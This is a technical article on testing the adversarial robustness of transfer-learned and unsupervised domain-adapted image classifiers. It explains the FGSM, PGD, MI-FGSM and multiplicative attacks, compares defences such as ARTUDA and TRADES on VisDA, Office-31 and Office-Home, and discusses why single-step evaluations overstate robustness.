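# Testing the adversarial robustness of transfer-learned and domain-adapted models with FGSM, PGD and MI-FGSM

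## Adapted models, adversarial examples and robust accuracy

Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately makes small changes to its input. In image classification, where a neural network sorts pictures into a fixed list of categories, a change too faint for a person to see can alter the network's answer. Researchers have mostly studied this weakness in networks trained and tested on images from the same collection. However, developers often take a network trained on one collection and fit it to another, either by further training on labelled images or, where the new images have no labels, by domain adaptation. The first systematic studies of the adversarial robustness of such adapted models date from 2021.

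### Fine-tuning and domain adaptation

Transfer learning means reusing a model trained on one task or dataset for another, usually by fine-tuning. Peng, Usman and colleagues (2017) give a typical example in *VisDA*. They started with AlexNet, an early image network, already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They replaced its last layer with a randomly initialised layer of twelve outputs, one for each of their categories, and continued training.

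A retrained model's accuracy depends on how well its new training images match the images it later classifies. When Peng and colleagues trained AlexNet on computer renderings of objects and tested it on photographs, its accuracy averaged 28% over the twelve categories. The same architecture reached 87% when trained on labelled photographs.

Labels for the photographs would close most of that gap, but labelling is slow and expensive. Unsupervised domain adaptation (UDA) does without them. The training algorithm receives a labelled dataset, the source domain, and a second set of images without labels, the target domain, and has to produce a classifier that makes few errors on the target. Lo and Patel (2022), in *Exploring Adversarially Robust Training for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, describe the usual objective as a sum of two losses:

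$$L_{\text{UDA}} = L_{\text{class}}\big(y_s,\; C(x_s)\big) + L_{\text{align}}\big(x_s,\; x_t\big)$$

where $x_s$ is a source image with label $y_s$, $x_t$ is a target image and $C(x)$ stands for the network's output scores. The first term, cross-entropy, is the ordinary classification loss, which grows as the probability of the right category shrinks. The second is a domain-alignment loss. It needs no target labels, because it only compares the internal features that the network computes for the two sets of images.

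The argument for the second term is based on a theorem by Ben-David and colleagues. Ignoring terms that shrink as the samples grow, a classifier's error on the target is at most the sum of its error on the source, a measure of the distance between the domains, and the combined error of the best single classifier for both. The bound is useless if this combined error is large. The distance is easier to estimate. A second classifier is trained to tell source images from target images, and the estimate is $2(1-2e)$, where $e$ is that classifier's error rate. The estimate is zero when the classifier does no better than chance and two when it makes no errors.

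Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, turned this estimate into a training method, DANN, on which many later UDA methods build. A DANN has a feature extractor, a label predictor and a domain classifier (also called a discriminator). Its objective is

$$E = \bar{L}_y - \lambda\left(\bar{L}_d^{\,source} + \bar{L}_d^{\,target}\right)$$

with $\bar{L}_y$ the average classification loss on source images, the two $\bar{L}_d$ terms the domain classifier's average losses, and $\lambda$ the weight of the alignment. The feature extractor and the label predictor adjust their weights to lower $E$, while the domain classifier adjusts its own to raise it. The domain classifier thus gets better at spotting where an image came from, and the feature extractor gets better at removing whatever gives the origin away. In code this takes one extra component,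 a gradient reversal layer, which passes features forward unchanged and multiplies the gradient by −1 on the way back.

Ganin and colleagues illustrate the effect on a toy problem with two interlocking half-moons of points, where the target set is the same figure rotated by 35 degrees. An ordinary network separates the source points but misclassifies some of the rotated ones, while DANN separates both sets. Other UDA algorithms change the alignment term. CDAN also gives the domain classifier information about the predicted category, and DAN, JAN and MDD minimise a statistical distance between the domains. The "adversary" in DANN's name is part of the network, and the objective does not involve deliberately altered images.

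### Adversarial examples and the threat model

An adversarial example is an input that lies very close to an ordinary one and that the model nevertheless gets wrong. "Very close" needs a number. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, fix a set of allowed perturbations $\delta$ for each image, and for most work in this area that set is the L-infinity ball:

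$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_j |\delta_j| \le \varepsilon$$

The attacker may change each pixel value by at most $\varepsilon$, the perturbation budget. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, $\varepsilon = 3$ lets a value of 120 become anything from 117 to 123. The attacker may change every value at once, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them. Many tiny changes that all push the output in the same direction can add up to a large change in the output.

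The L-infinity ball approximates the set of images that look the same to a person, and Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that better notions of visual similarity still need to be worked out. The definition also assumes that the perturbation doesn't change the image's true category. *Unsupervised Robust Domain Adaptation* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) states this assumption explicitly. It is safe when $\varepsilon$ is small and becomes less safe as $\varepsilon$ grows.

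The budget is one part of a threat model, which specifies what the attacker wants, knows and may do. *On the Robustness of Domain Adaption to Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhang, 2021) distinguishes untargeted attacks, which succeed with any wrong answer, from targeted attacks, which must produce a particular wrong answer. Most robustness figures for adapted models are for untargeted attacks.

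In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's architecture, loss function and weights, and can compute exactly how the loss responds to each pixel. FGSM, PGD and MI-FGSM all work this way, FGSM in a single step and the other two in several. In a black-box attack, the attacker does not have the weights. The attacker can instead query the model, or can train a surrogate model on similar data, attack that, and submit the resulting images to the target (a transfer-based black-box attack). Lo and Patel treat white-box access as the strongest setting and the standard one for judging defences. Few real attackers have that much access, but a defence that survives it does not depend on keeping the weights secret.

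### Robust accuracy as an upper bound

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after the attacker has maximised the loss within the budget. For $N$ test images $x_i$ with true categories $y_i$, and a classifier $f$ with weights $\theta$,

$$\mathrm{RA}(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i+\delta_i^{*})=y_i\right], \qquad \delta_i^{*}=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x_i+\delta,\,y_i)$$

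The bracket counts one for a correct answer and zero for a wrong one.

The worst-case perturbation $\delta_i^{*}$ is hard to find because the loss of a deep network has many separate peaks within the budget, and a practical attack climbs from its starting point to whichever peak it reaches. If the attack fails on an image, that image counts as robust, even if the attack missed a perturbation that would fool the model. The measured robust accuracy can therefore be higher than the accuracy under the true worst case, but never lower.

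If a model correctly classifies 100 clean images and an attack fools it on 60 of them, its robust accuracy on those images is 40%. A second, weaker attack fools it on only 50, but ten of those are images on which the first attack failed. Counting an image as robust only if both attacks fail on it lowers robust accuracy to 30%. Adding a third attack could lower the figure further but cannot raise it.

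Even a search that always found the permitted change with the highest cross-entropy could miss one that fools the model, because cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct category. Suppose one change leaves that probability at 40%, with two other categories at 30% each, and another leaves it at 45%, with a single other category at 55%. The first change has the higher loss, but only the second makes the model answer incorrectly.

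To estimate the gap in practice, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, using networks for handwritten digits and for CIFAR10, a set of small photographs. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much higher peaks in the loss than PGD does. The result is good evidence for the networks they examined, though they concede that isolated higher peaks could exist. It is weaker evidence for models with other defences, some of which make the gradients useless to an attacker without removing the damaging perturbations. This is called gradient masking. A rise in a defended model's robust accuracy is therefore not enough to tell whether damaging perturbations have become rarer or the attack has become worse at finding them.

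Low robust accuracies do not have this problem, because each figure is an upper bound and a stronger attack could only lower it. Awais, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, attacked target images with 20 steps of PGD at $\varepsilon = 3$. A network fine-tuned only on the synthetic source images of the VisDA benchmark classified 43% of clean photographs correctly, and DANN raised this to 71%. Both scored zero under attack. Across five UDA algorithms, the source-only network and three benchmarks, no model with ordinary pre-training scored above 6% under attack. Adaptation improved clean accuracy considerably but added almost no robustness.

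### Adversarial training and the missing labels

The most successful defence for ordinary classifiers is adversarial training, which Mądry and colleagues write as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\right]$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation trains the model on the images the attack produces. Each training step attacks the current model, then updates its weights so that it classifies the attacked images correctly.

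The attack uses the label $y$ to push the model's prediction away from the correct answer, and the weight update uses it to restore that answer. Only source images have labels, so the standard form of the method can run only on them, although the attacks that matter are on target images. Like the early studies, *A Step Towards Robust Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) seeks accuracy on both clean and attacked target images without using target labels in training.

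Lo and Patel tested two ways to train adversarially without target labels, using DANN on VisDA with FGSM at $\varepsilon = 3$ for both training and testing. Without any defence, the model had 73.2% clean and 21.2% robust accuracy. Adversarial training on the source images alone raised robust accuracy to 27.1% but cut clean accuracy to 62.9%. They then used the predictions of an already adapted model as pseudo-labels for the target images. Robust accuracy was again 27.1%, but clean accuracy fell to 33.1%. They attributed this to wrong pseudo-labels, which the model learns along with the right ones.

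A third route drops the label altogether and asks only that the model give the same answer for a target image and its attacked copy. Huang and colleagues tested a version of this on five UDA models and found that it gained little robustness and cost a lot of clean accuracy. Their explanation starts from an inequality. Write $h$ for the classifier, $x$ and $\tilde{x}$ for a clean target image and its attacked copy, and $f_T$ for the true labelling. The summed error on clean and attacked images then satisfies

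$$\epsilon_{\tilde{T}}(h(\tilde{x}), f_T)+\epsilon_T(h(x), f_T)\;\le\;\epsilon(h(\tilde{x}),h(x))+2\,\epsilon_T(h(x), f_T)$$

The first term on the right is the disagreement between the model's predictions on clean and adversarial inputs, and the second is ordinary target error. Without target labels, training can reduce the disagreement by moving the clean prediction towards the wrong adversarial one, which increases the second term. Huang and colleagues call this entanglement and describe it as irreconcilable.

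That seems too strong. A classifier that is right on every clean image and constant within the budget brings both terms to zero, so the inequality alone doesn't force a trade-off. The conflict comes from the training method. Lo and Patel's results are consistent with this. One of their variants also penalises disagreement within a single network, but it holds the clean prediction fixed while adjusting the attacked one, and it aligns both clean and attacked target images with the source. It kept 73.0% clean accuracy, almost the same as the undefended model, and reached 39.4% robust accuracy. However, the only attack tested was one-step FGSM, so the robust figure is a loose upper bound.

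### The defences in later comparisons

PGD-AT, the plain adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, trains only on images attacked with PGD. To lose less accuracy on clean images, TRADES trains on both clean and attacked images, using the model's output on each clean image as a soft label for the attacked copy.

Awais and colleagues avoid the label problem by doing the adversarial training on ImageNet, which has labels, before adaptation. Their robust pre-training replaces the usual ImageNet starting weights with adversarially trained ones and then runs an ordinary UDA algorithm. Robust Feature Adaptation (RFA) also adds a loss that pulls the adapting model's features towards those of several robust ImageNet models, so that two images with similar features in a robust model also have similar features in the adapting one. RFA generates no adversarial examples during adaptation.

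ARTUDA, from Lo and Patel, attacks the target images directly and trains the model to keep its output on the attacked copy close to its output on the clean one. It comes from the same series of experiments as the 73.0% variant above but groups clean and attacked images into training batches differently. Huang and colleagues' own method, DART, first trains an ordinary UDA model and freezes it, then uses its predictions to guide a second, robust model.

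### VisDA-2017, Office-31 and Office-Home

Nearly all the results for these defences come from three image collections. Peng and colleagues built VisDA-2017 to test adaptation from simulation to reality, with renderings of 1,907 3D models as the source. Office-31 shows objects in office settings and in pictures from the Amazon website. *Deep Hashing Network for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Venkateswara, Eusebio and colleagues, 2017) introduced Office-Home, which has about 15,500 images of everyday objects in four styles. The VisDA counts below come from Peng and colleagues, and the other counts come from Lo and Patel.

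| Benchmark | Categories | Domains and number of images |
|---|---|---|
| VisDA-2017 | 12 | Synthetic renderings 152,397; photographs from COCO 55,388; YouTube frames 72,372 |
| Office-31 | 31 | Amazon 2,817; Webcam 795; DSLR 498 |
| Office-Home | 65 | Art 2,427; Clipart 4,365; Product 4,439; Real-World 4,375 |

Published image counts sometimes differ. Zhang and colleagues report 4,652 images for Office-31, but the domain counts above add up to 4,110. Awais and colleagues give 280,000 as the size of VisDA's synthetic domain, though that is the total for the whole dataset.

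A more serious problem in comparing results is that robust accuracies reported on the same dataset can refer to quite different tasks. Each ordered pair of domains is a separate task, so Office-31 has six and Office-Home has twelve. Awais and colleagues average over all of them, while Lo and Patel report only DSLR to Webcam for Office-31 and Art to Clipart for Office-Home. DSLR to Webcam is among the easiest adaptation tasks because the two cameras photographed the same office. An undefended DANN reaches 98.0% clean accuracy on it, compared with 54.5% on Art to Clipart.

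VisDA has two sets of real images. Peng and colleagues supplied COCO photographs for tuning a method's settings and YouTube frames for the final test, because researchers had been tuning on labelled test data that a UDA user would not have in practice. Lo and Patel's "Real" domain has 55,400 images, almost the same number as the COCO set, so their VisDA results come from the images meant for tuning rather than the separate test set.

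## How FGSM, PGD and MI-FGSM work and what they report on the same models

FGSM, PGD and MI-FGSM all use the gradient of the loss with respect to the image to find damaging changes within the budget. The gradient has one entry for each pixel value, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. Backpropagation computes this gradient just as it computes weight gradients during training, but the attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image.

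The attacks differ in how many times they compute the gradient, where they start, and whether earlier gradients influence later steps. On one adapted model without a defence, robust accuracy was 52.7% under FGSM but 0.9% under PGD.

### FGSM

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the Fast Gradient Sign Method. The attacker runs the image $x$ through the network, computes the loss for its true category $y$, and backpropagates to get the gradient. The attacker then keeps only the sign of each entry, multiplies it by the budget $\varepsilon$, and adds the result to the image:

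$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The formula comes from treating the loss as a straight-line function of the pixels. Write $g_j$ for the gradient entry of pixel value $j$ and $\delta_j$ for the change to it. Near the clean image,

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \sum_j g_j\,\delta_j$$

Each term in the sum involves only one pixel value, so the attacker can maximise the terms separately. The best change is $+\varepsilon$ where $g_j$ is positive and $-\varepsilon$ where it is negative, which gives a predicted rise of $\varepsilon\sum_j|g_j|$. Every pixel value with a non-zero gradient moves by the full $\varepsilon$, even if its gradient is tiny.

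For a linear unit with $n$ inputs and weights of average magnitude $m$, these small changes add up to a change of $\varepsilon m n$ in the output. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and training on them offers little protection. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on digits with random noise of $\pm\varepsilon$ added to each pixel, and it misclassified 86.2% of FGSM images, compared with 89.4% without the noise.

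FGSM's linear reasoning is exact for logistic regression, a linear classifier with two categories, so the attack finds the most damaging change its budget allows. With a budget of a quarter of the full brightness range, it raised such a classifier's error rate at telling threes from sevens from 1.6% to 99%. For a deep network, the reasoning is only an approximation. The 89.4% error rate is good evidence that the network behaves linearly enough for a linear attack to work on most images, but it doesn't show that the remaining 10.6% are safe.

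### I-FGSM and PGD

A gradient computed at the clean image may be a poor guide at the edge of the budget. The obvious remedy is to take small steps and recompute it after each one. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, did this with what they called the basic iterative method, usually abbreviated to I-FGSM:

$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big\{x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y)\big)\big\}$$

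Here $\alpha$ is the step size. Clipping moves any pixel value outside the allowed range to the nearest allowed value. If the original value is 120 and the budget is 3, a step to 124 is clipped to 123. Clipping also keeps values between 0 and 255, so the result is still a valid image. Kurakin and colleagues moved each pixel value by 1 per step and took slightly more steps than a pixel needs to reach the edge of the allowed range, with 20 steps for a budget of 16. Each step requires one forward and one backward pass through the network, so an attack of 20 steps takes about 20 times as much computation as FGSM.

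Mądry and colleagues called the multi-step attack projected gradient descent, because it amounts to descent on the negative of the loss. In their experiments, PGD begins by adding a random perturbation within the budget to the image. It then repeats

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y)\big)\big)$$

for a fixed number of steps. $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed perturbations, and the projection $\Pi$ replaces a point outside it with the closest point inside. For the L-infinity ball this is the same as clipping each value separately.

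I-FGSM and PGD differ only in where they start. I-FGSM begins at the clean image and gives the same result every time, while PGD begins at a random point nearby. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks with Better Optimizer* (2020) makes the same distinction, but in practice the name "PGD" does not always show whether an attack used a random start. In AdverTorch, the attack library that Lo and Patel used for their adapted models, users can turn the random start on or off. *VITA* (2022), a paper on data augmentation, lists its AdverTorch settings in full. Its PGD and I-FGSM attacks both use a budget of 0.03, a step of 0.001 and 40 iterations, and the PGD call also turns on the random start.

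FGSM also has variants with a random start. The attack library *Torchattacks* (2020) includes one that starts at a random point, takes a single step of 10/255, and projects the result back into a budget of 8/255. In a results table, "FGSM" usually means the plain version, which Lo and Patel describe as PGD with one step and no random start.

### MI-FGSM

I-FGSM and PGD use only the current gradient. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, argued that such an attack can easily end up on a poor local peak of the loss. They borrowed momentum from the training of neural networks, where a running sum of past gradients smooths the path. Their Momentum Iterative FGSM begins at the clean image with an accumulated gradient $g_0$ of zero and performs $T$ steps. In each step, the attacker

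1. computes the gradient of the loss at the current image,
2. divides it by its L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its entries,
3. adds the result to the accumulated gradient, after multiplying the old sum by a decay factor $\mu$,
4. moves every pixel value by $\alpha$ in the direction of the sign of the new sum.

In symbols,

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\,g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y)}{\|\nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1}), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\varepsilon}{T}$$

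The division keeps one large gradient from dominating the sum, since gradient size varies from step to step. With $\mu = 0$, past gradients are not used and the attack is I-FGSM. With $\mu = 1$, the value Dong and colleagues used, all past gradients count equally.

MI-FGSM uses a step size of $\varepsilon/T$, so a pixel value that moves in the same direction at every step ends exactly at the edge of the budget, and the attack needs no clipping. Later implementations often drop this rule. *Torchattacks* adds a projection, and *VITA* runs MI-FGSM with the same 40 steps of 0.001 as its PGD attack, which add up to 0.04 and exceed the budget of 0.03. In that form, MI-FGSM differs from PGD only in the accumulated gradient and the starting point.

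Dong and colleagues tested MI-FGSM on 1,000 ImageNet images that all their networks classified correctly, with a budget of 16 and ten steps. When they attacked four ordinarily trained networks with full access to the weights, FGSM succeeded on 55.3% to 72.9% of the images, I-FGSM on 98.6% to 100%, and MI-FGSM on 98.5% to 100%. The two iterative attacks differed by at most 0.1 percentage points, or one image, on any network. Momentum helped when they applied the altered images to other networks.

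These white-box figures are too close to 100% to show which iterative attack is stronger. A fairer comparison needs models that withstand part of the attack, such as the defended models of Lo and Patel.

### The three attacks on two pixels

A very small example shows where the attacks part ways. Take an image with two pixels, which the attacker may change by $a$ and $b$, each between −3 and 3. Suppose that the loss is

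$$L(a,b) = a + 0.2b - 0.4ab$$

and that the model's prediction flips once the loss exceeds 4.5. The gradient is $(1-0.4b,\; 0.2-0.4a)$.

At the clean image, where both changes are zero, the gradient is (1, 0.2). Both entries are positive, so FGSM raises both pixels by the full budget, to (3, 3). The straight-line approximation gives a loss of 3.6 there, but the true loss is 3 + 0.6 − 3.6 = 0, the same as before the attack. The product term cancels the gain, and FGSM misses this because that term contributes nothing to the gradient at the clean image. An evaluation that used only FGSM would therefore count this image as robust.

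It is not robust, since the loss at (3, −3) is 6.0. I-FGSM with steps of size 1 finds that point:

| Step | Gradient before the step | Position after the step | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.0, 0.2) | (1, 1) | 0.8 |
| 2 | (0.6, −0.2) | (2, 0) | 2.0 |
| 3 | (1.0, −0.6) | (3, −1) | 4.0 |
| 4 | (1.4, −1.0) | (3, −2) | 5.0 |
| 5 | (1.8, −1.0) | (3, −3) | 6.0 |

The first step goes in the same direction as FGSM. After that step, $a$ is large enough that the second gradient entry changes sign, so $b$ reverses direction. From the fourth step on, clipping holds $a$ at 3. The prediction flips at the fourth step, so an attack with only three steps would have failed, ending with a loss of 4.0.

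MI-FGSM with a decay factor of 1 and the same step size takes the same path, because the accumulated gradient has the same signs as the current one at every step. At the second step, the normalised entries for $b$ are 0.17 from the first gradient and −0.25 from the second, so their sum is only slightly negative, at −0.08. Without the normalisation, the entries would be 0.2 and −0.2, so $b$ would not move in that step.

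Momentum can also make the attack worse. If both attacks follow the rule of Dong and colleagues and divide the budget into five steps of 0.6, I-FGSM ends at (3, −1.8) with a loss of 4.8 and flips the prediction, while MI-FGSM ends at (3, −0.6) with a loss of 3.6 and fails to flip it. The first gradient stays in MI-FGSM's running sum and pushes $b$ upwards for one step too many, and at this step size too few steps remain to make up for it. In other loss landscapes, momentum helps by carrying the attack across a small dip that would stop I-FGSM.

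PGD's outcome depends on its random start. From (1, −1), two unit steps reach the maximum loss of 6.0. From (−2, 2), three steps lead to the corner (−3, 3), where the loss is only 1.2. The gradient at that corner points out of the allowed square, so projection returns every further step to the corner. If the steps are very small, two ninths of all starting points end there. A second random start would probably avoid the corner, whereas I-FGSM follows the same path on every run.

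### Results on twelve adapted models

Lo and Patel presented ARTUDA at the Asian Conference on Computer Vision in December 2022. Their results are among the few that cover all three attacks on the same adapted models. They trained a DANN with a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer image network, in four ways on each of three adaptation tasks. Natural training uses only clean images, and the other three methods are the defences PGD-AT, TRADES and ARTUDA. Every attack had a budget of 3. FGSM took one step and the other attacks took three. The figures are accuracies in per cent, and the last column is for a fourth attack, MultAdv.

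| Task | Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD | MI-FGSM | MultAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisDA-2017 | Natural | 73.2 | 21.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| | PGD-AT | 60.5 | 34.6 | 21.3 | 22.7 | 7.8 |
| | TRADES | 64.0 | 42.1 | 29.7 | 31.2 | 16.4 |
| | ARTUDA | 65.5 | 52.5 | 44.3 | 45.0 | 27.3 |
| Office-31, DSLR to Webcam | Natural | 98.0 | 52.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| | PGD-AT | 95.3 | 91.8 | 68.2 | 66.5 | 31.4 |
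| | TRADES | 88.4 | 85.3 | 66.4 | 67.0 | 28.2 |
| | ARTUDA | 96.5 | 95.2 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 77.1 |
| Office-Home, Art to Clipart | Natural | 54.5 | 26.4 | 4.7 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| | PGD-AT | 42.5 | 38.8 | 36.0 | 35.8 | 21.7 |
| | TRADES | 49.3 | 45.1 | 41.6 | 41.6 | 22.5 |
| | ARTUDA | 54.0 | 49.5 | 41.3 | 39.9 | 21.6 |

FGSM overstates robustness in every row, and by far the most for the undefended models. The naturally trained VisDA model withstands FGSM on 21.2% of the photographs but PGD on only 0.9%, so at least 95% of the images that pass the FGSM test are not robust. On Office-31 the share is 98%. For ARTUDA on VisDA it is at least 16%, and more PGD steps would raise it.

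FGSM overestimates robustness most on undefended models, so it can also make a good defence look less useful than it is. On Office-31, ARTUDA beats natural training by 42.5 points under FGSM and by 91.6 under PGD, so an evaluation with FGSM alone would have missed more than half of the improvement.

On Office-Home the error goes the other way. ARTUDA leads TRADES by 4.4 points under FGSM (49.5% to 45.1%), but trails by 0.3 points under PGD and by 1.7 under MI-FGSM (39.9% to 41.6%). Its lead under FGSM mostly reflects its accuracy on clean images, which is 4.7 points higher than that of TRADES, because FGSM lowers both models' accuracy by similar amounts (4.5 points for ARTUDA and 4.2 for TRADES). PGD lowers ARTUDA's accuracy by 12.7 points and that of TRADES by only 7.7, which is enough to eliminate the lead.

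This does not show that TRADES is the more robust method on Office-Home, because differences this small could easily come from the randomness of training. The Clipart domain has 4,365 images, so 0.3 points is about 13 images and 1.7 points is about 74. Lo and Patel give a single figure for each combination, with no spread over repeated training runs. It is safer to conclude only that ARTUDA's advantage over TRADES on this task disappears under an iterative attack. On VisDA, ARTUDA keeps its advantage, leading by 10.4 points under FGSM, 14.6 under PGD and 13.8 under MI-FGSM.

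PGD and MI-FGSM give nearly the same accuracies. Over the twelve models, they differ by 0.8 points on average and never by more than 1.9, while FGSM and PGD differ by 15.6 points on average. MI-FGSM is stronger than PGD on six models, weaker on four and equal on two. Switching from PGD to MI-FGSM changes the order of the defences only on Office-31, where TRADES overtakes PGD-AT by half a point, or four of 795 images. Most of the defended models have accuracies far from zero, unlike the ImageNet networks of Dong and colleagues, so there was plenty of room for momentum to lower accuracy further than PGD did.

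Lo and Patel do not state the step size or the decay factor, and both matter with only three steps. With a step size of 1, a pixel that starts at its clean value reaches the edge of the budget only if it moves in the same direction at every step. A smaller step would leave part of the budget unused. Without these settings, a reader cannot tell whether MI-FGSM is slightly weaker on VisDA because of the attack itself or because of how Lo and Patel configured it.

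### MultAdv

The fourth attack multiplies pixel values where the others add to them. Lo and Patel (2020), in *MultAV*, developed it for video, taking their inspiration from speckle, the grainy noise in radar and ultrasound images whose strength depends on the signal. Each step multiplies or divides a pixel value by a factor $\alpha_m$ slightly above 1, depending on the sign of the gradient:

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}\big\{x_t \cdot \alpha_m^{\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y))}\big\}, \qquad \max\left(\frac{x_{t+1}}{x},\, \frac{x}{x_{t+1}}\right) \le \varepsilon_m$$

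The budget $\varepsilon_m$ limits the ratio between the new value and the original one. With a limit of 1.04, a bright value of 200 can move between about 192 and 208, while a dark value of 25 can only move between 24 and 26. A value of zero cannot change. The perturbation is therefore strongest in the bright parts of an image, and the outline of the object is clearly visible in Lo and Patel's difference maps.

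The multiplicative attack was designed to test whether defences against additive changes also work against other kinds. A video network with no defence classified 7.2% of multiplicatively attacked clips correctly, compared with 41.6% after adversarial training on additive PGD and 47.0% after training on the multiplicative attack itself. In two versions with extra layers that remove noise from the features, the gap between the two kinds of training was more than 11 points. Training on additive PGD therefore protects against the multiplicative attack far better than no defence, but less well than training on that attack.

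MultAdv also gives the lowest accuracy in every row of the results for adapted models. On VisDA, ARTUDA's accuracy is 44.3% under PGD and 27.3% under MultAdv, and on Office-Home the three defences are within a point of one another under MultAdv. MultAdv uses a different threat model, so these results should not be read as the closest estimate of the true worst case under PGD's. In the video experiments, Lo and Patel paired a ratio of 1.04 with an additive budget of 4. At that ratio a pixel value of 200 may rise by 8, twice what the additive budget allows. Many MultAdv images therefore probably lie outside the L-infinity ball, and a model's failure on them does not lower its robust accuracy within the ball. Lo and Patel do not give the ratio for the adapted models, so the lower accuracies may come from the multiplicative form of the perturbation or simply from larger changes.

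### What a high or low score is evidence of

Low accuracy under attack shows that a model is vulnerable, even if the attack is weak. When Mądry and colleagues attacked an ordinary handwritten-digit classifier with FGSM, its accuracy fell from 99.2% to 6.4%.

High accuracy under FGSM is much weaker evidence of robustness. Mądry and colleagues mention an earlier defence with a reported accuracy of 70% at a budget of 0.7, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. With any budget above 0.5, an attacker can turn every image the same uniform grey. A classifier must then give every image the same label, so it can be right only about the images of one category. The reported accuracy reached 70% only because the evaluation relied on FGSM, which did not find this change.

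FGSM scores are least informative for a model trained on FGSM images. Mądry and colleagues found that with large perturbation budgets, such a model overfits to the narrow set of perturbations FGSM produces and has no robustness against PGD. The problem is milder with small budgets, because the loss is often close to linear and FGSM lands near the points PGD finds. Lo and Patel's preliminary results fit the milder case. ARTUDA scored 41.4% under FGSM after training on FGSM images, and 52.5% under the same attack after training on three-step PGD images. We would expect the first model to score higher than the second under FGSM if it had overfitted badly to that attack. The first model would still need a PGD test, because its score under PGD could be much lower than 41.4%.

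PGD largely corrects the error FGSM makes by following a single straight line. On the CIFAR10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained adversarially, FGSM left 56.1% accuracy and seven steps of PGD left 50.0%. If a model's gradients are informative, PGD gives a reasonable estimate of what other gradient attacks would achieve. Accuracy under PGD is still only an upper bound on the model's true robust accuracy. PGD's main weakness is its dependence on the gradient. Where the gradient is zero, its sign is also zero, so the attack does not move.

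MI-FGSM has the same weakness. Its first step from the clean image is identical to that of I-FGSM, because the accumulated gradient contains only the current one. In a three-step attack, momentum can therefore affect only the last two steps, and only those pixels where the old gradients outweigh a new one of the opposite sign. Both attacks normally maximise the same cross-entropy loss, so they also share that loss's weaknesses. If a defence makes the gradients useless, PGD and MI-FGSM will both fail, and their matching results will look like evidence that the model is robust.

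Two attacks can produce the same accuracy while fooling the model on different images. Lo and Patel report accuracy separately for each attack, so the overlap is unknown. It is probably large because the attacks are so similar, but an evaluator who has run both can check this with almost no extra computation and report the share of images that the model classifies correctly under both.

The training method makes the agreement even less informative. All three defences in the results above were trained on three-step PGD images with a budget of 3, and the PGD column tests them with the same attack at the same settings. MI-FGSM is a minor variation on PGD. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a checklist by Carlini and colleagues, recommends a diverse set of attacks, especially for defences trained on one kind, and warns against running several nearly identical ones. It also recommends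 at least one attack that does not use gradients.

Comparing FGSM with PGD is a more useful check than comparing PGD with MI-FGSM. An iterative attack should lower accuracy more than a single-step attack, and if it doesn't, something is wrong with the defence or the evaluation. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) describes how the original evaluation of Sabre, a published defence, reported higher accuracy under 100 iterations of PGD than under one step of FGSM. That evaluation also reported results for several nearly identical attacks. PGD lowers accuracy more than FGSM on all twelve of Lo and Patel's adapted models, and their appendix lists this comparison among its basic sanity tests.

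Evaluators now often check PGD results with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) uses it for this reason, citing the same checklist. Two of its attacks are versions of PGD with different losses and an automatic step size, and a third searches for the nearest point at which the prediction changes. The fourth, Square Attack, needs only the model's outputs, so it can still find damaging changes when the gradients are useless.

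## Labels, data and gradients the attacker is given

For an ordinary classifier, the attacker computes the gradient $\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)$ from the network's weights, a test image and that image's label. For a model adapted to unlabelled data, the evaluator has to decide whether the attacker knows the label, which parts of the network to compute the loss through, and whether the test image may be one that was used in training.

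### True labels and pseudo-labels

The evaluator of an adapted model needs target labels to compute accuracy, even if none were available for training, and so only has to decide whether the attack may use them too. Lo and Patel assume that it may, following Awais and colleagues and *Exploring Robustness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Semantic Segmentation* (2021), a study of networks that assign a category to every pixel. The usual argument for white-box access, that a test should assume the strongest attacker, also applies to the labels.

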